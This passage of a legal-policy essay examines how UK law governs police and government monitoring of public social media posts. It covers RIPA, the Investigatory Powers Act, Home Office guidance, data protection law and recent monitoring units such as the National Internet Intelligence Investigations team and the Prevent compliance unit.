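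Mistaken identity was a problem before social media. Romania's file on Rotaru recorded that he had been a "legionnaire", a member of a fascist movement, and a Romanian court found that the entry probably referred to another man of the same name. The Strasbourg court counted the authorities' refusal to let him refute the information as part of the interference with his private life. An officer searching for a name online can easily make the same mistake, and if the officer keeps no record, the misidentified person has no entry to correct.

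Edwards and Urquhart treated accuracy as a side issue and gave no error rates. Their warning is plausible, but they didn't show how often police act on a misread post or whether software misreads posts more often than officers do.

### What newer tools change

Edwards and Urquhart exaggerated somewhat when they wrote that the distinction between structured and unstructured data had collapsed. In 2015 a search engine returned a list of links, and an officer still had to open them, work out which concerned the right person and make sense of them. Large language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots, can do much of that reading and write a summary. The argument therefore describes what is technically possible in 2026 better than what was possible in 2015, though what police actually do with such tools is a separate question.

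Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (July 2026) reports that tools being developed with the American software company Palantir will let investigators use AI to analyse data extracted from mobile phones and to process sensitive data. Most of this phone data is not public, so the report is not evidence that British police use AI to profile people from public posts. One may reasonably infer that software able to sort through years of someone's messages could also sort through their tweets.

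Intelligence agencies work under different rules. In the Netherlands, a 2017 law lets the civilian and military intelligence services collect and process publicly accessible data, including personal data. According to *Automated OSINT*, a report by CTIVD, the committee that oversees those services, Dutch lawmakers did not regard open-source work as intrusive. Edwards and Urquhart attacked a similar assumption. The Dutch scholar Brinkhoff has argued that police data mining needs its own legislation.

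Computer Weekly also expects the British plans to bring a huge increase in data sharing between police forces. If the shared records include social media material, a screenshot that one force saved after a march could turn up years later when an officer in another force searches for a name that appears in it. Edwards and Urquhart could object to that without their new argument, because the police would be storing the information and *Rotaru* might already cover that storage.

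## When do police need permission to collect public posts, and what did the authors propose?

If Article 8 covers open posts, the police need a law that allows them to collect those posts. In 2015 the obvious one was RIPA, which Parliament had passed before social media existed. Lawyers therefore had to fit posts into the older categories of directed surveillance, covert human sources and interception.

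### Directed surveillance

Under RIPA, surveillance is "directed" if all of these are true:

- It is covert, meaning that the police carry it out in a way calculated to keep people unaware that it is or may be taking place.
- It does not involve watching what goes on inside a home or private vehicle, which counts as "intrusive" surveillance and has stricter rules.
- The police are doing it for a specific investigation or operation.
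- It is likely to produce private information about someone, whether or not that person is the target.
- It is not an immediate response to events, such as following a mugger from the scene.

A senior police officer can authorise the collection of public posts without asking a judge or a minister. Private information includes anything relating to a person's private or family life, so a public post complaining about an epilepsy clinic could easily qualify.

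Police who carry out directed surveillance without authorisation do not automatically break the law. The Information Rights and Wrongs blog post *Monitoring of blogs and lawful/unlawful surveillance* quotes a ruling by the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. In *C v The Police*, the tribunal explained that RIPA contains no general ban on unauthorised directed surveillance. But the police may be acting unlawfully under the Human Rights Act if the surveillance interferes with someone's Article 8 rights and they have no other legal authority for it.

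### Fake profiles and private messages

Police need a different authorisation to use a covert human intelligence source, such as an informer or an undercover officer. Demos applied this category to officers who use fake profiles to get into closed accounts or groups. Edwards and Urquhart mention that British police posed as children on the social network Bebo to attract adults trying to groom children. The category could also cover an officer who posts provocative views under a false name, even on an open forum.

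The Surveillance Commissioners, who inspected how public authorities used these powers, thought the important question was whether the officer formed a relationship. According to their guidance, which the campaign group Privacy International reproduces in *Office of Surveillance Commissioners Guidance*, an officer needs authorisation as a covert source to establish or maintain a relationship with someone online, but not merely to read the site. They advised against using a false identity covertly without at least a directed surveillance authorisation if the officer was likely to obtain private information, though setting one up was not unlawful.

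Interception required a warrant, and RIPA allowed a warrant only for a message "in the course of transmission". That phrase is easy to apply to a phone call, which ends when the callers hang up, but harder to apply to a direct message. RIPA extended transmission to any time when the system was storing a message so that the recipient could collect it "or otherwise have access to it". Suppose the imaginary woman going on Saturday's march messages a friend on Monday, the friend reads the message on Tuesday and the police copy it from the platform on Friday. One could argue that transmission ended on Tuesday, or that it continued for as long as the friend could reread the message.

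In *R v Coulson* (2013), a case about journalists who hacked phones, the court held that voicemails were still in transmission after their recipients had listened to them, partly because the messages were tied to the phone company's system and people could not easily move them elsewhere. Edwards and Urquhart doubted whether this reasoning covered social media, because although posts also sit on a company's system, anyone can copy and paste text. They also pointed out that if a message stayed in transmission forever, rules meant for intercepting live communication would apply to years of old correspondence.

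Parliament settled this in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Police can now intercept a message at any time while the system stores it, before or after transmission, regardless of when the friend read it.

### Is reading a tweet covert?

An officer who reads a public tweet could only be carrying out directed surveillance, because they have neither deceived anyone nor intercepted anything. In 2011, a contributor to a police web forum writing as "Sailor" thought it was obvious that officers didn't need RIPA authorisation to monitor public posts. The legal scholar Alisdair Gillespie had argued more carefully in 2009 that viewing public posts was unlikely to be covert, because people must be aware that the authorities could look at them.

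Micheál O'Floinn and David Ormerod argued in the *Criminal Law Review* in 2011 that if an officer calculates that the target will be unaware of the surveillance, the case law points towards a need for authorisation. Edwards and Urquhart agreed, and noted that police would then need many more authorisations than they seemed to be getting.

RIPA's definition of "covert" supports arguments on both sides. Gillespie can point out that surveillance is covert only if people are unaware that it "is or may be" happening, and everyone knows that the police may read Twitter. But everyone also knows that the police sometimes follow people down the street, and nobody concludes that following a suspect therefore isn't covert. The woman may know that officers read tweets but not that one of them reads hers every morning.

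The word "calculated" is more of a problem for O'Floinn and Ormerod, because an officer who opens a public page in the ordinary way may not have thought about whether its owner will notice. Their argument is stronger when police choose a tool because it leaves no trace. In Salman Butt's case in 2019, the Court of Appeal took a view closer to Gillespie's, holding that the government's searches were neither surveillance nor covert.

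Demos took a position in between. It thought police should get a directed surveillance authorisation to build a detailed profile of a named person from open sources, especially if they used manual or automated techniques to recognise names. It also wanted authorisation for technically open pages where people still expected privacy, such as the choir's. Demos therefore agrees with Edwards and Urquhart about the officer who compiles a file on the woman, but disagrees with them about less targeted collection, which is probably much more common.

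The Surveillance Commissioners also took a middle position, advising that police did not usually need authorisation to view posts whose authors had left privacy settings off, but that repeat viewing might count as directed surveillance. In an annual report quoted by Information Rights and Wrongs, the Chief Surveillance Commissioner, Sir Christopher Rose, warned that authorities short of money might be tempted to investigate people from a desktop, and added that "just because one can, does not mean one should." In his report for 2014–15, he noted that authorities were using social networking sites "perhaps more than ever".

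Edwards and Urquhart wrote that there was no authoritative guidance on the subject. This may be because few people outside the authorities had seen the commissioners' advice, which was criticised on the same blog as "effectively, secret".

Data protection law gave people little extra help. Under the Data Protection Act 1998, the police were exempt from many of the usual duties when they were preventing or detecting crime, and they did not need anyone's consent to collect data. During the 2011 riots, the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, claimed no jurisdiction over how police acquired social media posts and texts. The police still had to follow rules about how long they kept data and how securely they stored it. People could also ask what the police held about them, and the police could refuse only if answering would be likely to harm their work. John Catt, for example,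 had obtained his records this way. Edwards and Urquhart were therefore wrong to write that people had no right to ask.

### What Edwards and Urquhart proposed

In one sentence of the article's conclusion, Edwards and Urquhart proposed that the law should recognise open posts as a category of data whose collection must be "properly and appropriately authorized under investigatory powers law". They did not want to ban the collection of these posts.

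Edwards and Urquhart did not say who should give the authorisation or how much collection should require it. They also did not propose audits or a limit on how long police could keep the posts. Early in the article they asked what redress people should have if police misused their posts, but they did not return to the question.

A proposal is hard to judge without these details. Requiring a judge to approve every name search would halt much routine police work, while letting a senior officer approve a month of searches at once might change very little. Edwards and Urquhart may have wanted more than the internal authorisation that directed surveillance already required. Siding with O'Floinn and Ormerod could imply that they were satisfied with it, but their remark that police could collect most open posts without a political warrant, "let alone" a judicial one, suggests that they may not have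 been.

Edwards and Urquhart also discussed a stronger safeguard, the "double lock" in the Investigatory Powers Bill, which was then before Parliament. It would have required both a minister and a judge to approve the hacking of computer equipment, except in emergencies. They thought this might be helpful, but they were discussing police who break into closed accounts by technical means, not police who read open posts. Under the Act that Parliament passed, police hacking needs approval from a chief constable, instead of a minister, and from a judicial commissioner.

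Graham Wood, a legal officer at Privacy International, made a similar demand in *Social media intelligence, the wayward child of open source intelligence* (2016). Wood argued that lawmakers should stop treating social media like newspapers and other open sources and regulate it separately. He called social media a "pseudo-private space" and wanted strong regulation, but likewise did not say what the rules should be.

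Graham Wood also cited a survey by the Norwegian Board of Technology about police monitoring of open social media. Forty per cent of respondents thought the police should do it, and 40% said it would stop them from using words they expected the police to monitor. This is some evidence for the chilling effect that Søe and Rønn described, although people do not always predict their own behaviour well.

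### The rules since 2016

As Edwards and Urquhart had predicted, the Investigatory Powers Act did not create the category they wanted. It replaced RIPA's rules on interception but left its rules on directed surveillance and covert sources in place. It also created a single Investigatory Powers Commissioner to oversee these powers.

The more important changes for open posts came in guidance. In the online activity section of its *Covert surveillance and property interference code of practice*, updated in February 2024, the Home Office accepts much of Edwards and Urquhart's argument. It advises that using the internet may itself count as a technique calculated to keep someone unaware of surveillance, even if the officer does nothing more to hide, which is close to what O'Floinn and Ormerod had argued. It also accepts that people may keep some privacy in open posts, whether or not they have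 used privacy settings, because they did not publish them for use in a covert investigation. It warns that several records together may amount to private information even if none of them does separately.

Under the Home Office code, however, people who post on sites meant for a wide audience are "less likely" to have a reasonable expectation of privacy, and officers mostly have to "consider" authorisation rather than obtain it. The code is also only guidance, although courts and the tribunal can take it into account.

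Two exceptions cover much of the monitoring that police do during riots and large events. Officers do not normally need authorisation for general observation, such as searching social media for the name of an event they are policing. They also don't need it to monitor accounts as an immediate response to a public order incident when they have no time to apply. However, a search for a particular group may need authorisation, especially if officers store the results.

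Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 now governs how police handle personal data. They must have the person's consent or need the data for a law enforcement task. Their use of sensitive data, such as political opinions, must be "strictly necessary" and meet one of a list of conditions. One condition is that the person has "manifestly" made the data public, so the old argument about what people meant to publish continues.

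Parliament instead relaxed the safeguards for the intelligence services. The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 loosened the rules on their use of bulk datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. According to Privacy International's *Social media monitoring in the UK*, the factors in judging that expectation include whether people made the data public themselves and whether it is already widely known. Privacy International fears that the looser rules could cover years of social media posts. Edwards and Urquhart had suspected in 2015 that the authorities might one day use the rules on bulk datasets to defend collecting posts wholesale. But the 2024 change gives the police no new power.

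### One officer and one profile

Suppose a police officer investigating a plan to block a road during a march hears a woman's name, types it into a search engine, finds her profile and reads it once. Under the Home Office code, this is simple reconnaissance and is unlikely to need authorisation. But if the officer already intends to record her habits and associates, authorisation may be advisable even for that single visit.

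The officer then returns to the profile every day. The viewing is now persistent and aimed at one person, so the officer should consider getting a directed surveillance authorisation. If the officer is also taking notes, going without one would be hard to justify.

Next, the officer enters her name into software that gathers ten years of her posts and summarises them. The Home Office advises that using a search tool does not remove the need for authorisation, and that entering a person's name into an automated search is a reason to consider it. This is true even if some of the posts are old. The officer should also consider her friends, because the software will collect their information too.

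Finally, the officer sends her a friend request from a fake profile. If she accepts and the officer only reads her closed posts, the Surveillance Commissioners' guidance called for at least a directed surveillance authorisation, because the officer has covertly bypassed her privacy settings. Once the officer starts chatting with her, the guidance required the officer to be authorised as a covert human source.

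Edwards and Urquhart worried most about the initial search for a person's name, which is the step least likely to need approval under these rules.

### What the authorities do in practice

*Managing Threats Project Report* found that police regarded collecting open posts as fairer and more proportionate than other tactics. That is usually true compared with sending an undercover officer into a protest group. But reading posts is cheap, whereas the expense of undercover operations limits how many people the police can watch that way.

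Some forces now employ people specifically for this work. In *Diary of an internet intelligence investigation researcher*, Hancock (2025) describes a job at Thames Valley Police that involves gathering online intelligence about protests, community tensions and national incidents.

After riots in the summer of 2024, which followed the murder of three girls in Southport, the government announced a National Internet Intelligence Investigations team. The Independent's *Elite police unit to monitor social media for anti-migrant posts* reported that the team would draw officers from across England and Wales and look for early signs of unrest. The team resembles the central hub that HMIC called for after the 2011 riots.

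The unit had referred 106 posts to local forces by August 2026, according to figures released under freedom of information law. The Free Speech Union reported the figures in *Elite police squad reports over 100 social media posts to local forces* (2026), which directs readers to coverage in *The Telegraph*. Fifty of the referrals came in June, after the murder of a student led to protests in Southampton. The Free Speech Union is a campaign group that has supported people prosecuted over posts about Southport, so it is not neutral. The figures do not show how many posts the unit read to find those 106, or what the local forces did with them.

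The National Police Coordination Centre, which hosts the unit, describes its work as "strategic insight" into protest. Watching for unrest in general probably counts as general observation and needs no authorisation. But a referral draws a local force's attention to a particular post. If officers then decide to monitor the person who posted it, they should consider getting authorisation.

Public bodies other than the police have sometimes kept poor records of their social media monitoring. In 2020 Privacy International reported on freedom of information requests to 136 local councils, more than 60% of which said they monitored social media, for purposes including council tax and children's social care. The group found that councils did not record when they had looked at someone's posts or check whether the monitoring worked. Councils also disagreed about the law. Blaenau Gwent said that browsing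 a suspect's open Facebook page was not covert, while Arun said that repeated viewing might be directed surveillance. The Department for Work and Pensions did instruct its fraud investigators, in writing, to keep a full audit trail, and warned them that RIPA might apply if they viewed someone's social media more than twice.

After its investigation, Privacy International asked the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office to clarify the law. Some years later, it reported that the office had still not done so. Asking public bodies directly has not always worked either. The Department for Education told the group in August 2022 that it did not monitor social media. In October 2023, *The Observer* revealed that the department had kept files, some of them 60 pages long, on the social media activity of at least nine education experts.

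A more recent case involves critics of Prevent, the government's counter-extremism programme. Smith (2026), in *Government monitoring X for people who publicly criticise Prevent*, describes documents that the campaign group Rights & Security International obtained about the Prevent Standards and Compliance Unit, which is linked to the Home Office. Between March 2024 and February 2025, the unit logged 77 "observations" about people critical of Prevent. Most came from X (formerly Twitter), and many were posts by individuals, but the unit also logged newspaper articles and material about organisations such as the Open Rights Group.

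The explanation may be harmless. The unit classed these items as "open-source complaints" and tried to verify the allegations. A body that wants to know whether Prevent is going wrong has good reason to read its critics, but it could presumably investigate an allegation without recording who made it. It is also unclear whether the unit used automated tools or what else it did with the posts.

RIPA probably hardly applies to this kind of monitoring, because directed surveillance must be authorised for a specific investigation on grounds set out in the Act, such as preventing crime. That would leave Article 8 and data protection law, which people can hardly rely on if they don't know anyone has logged their posts. The Home Office at first refused to release the information about the unit, and released it only after Smith's organisation appealed successfully to the Information Commissioner.
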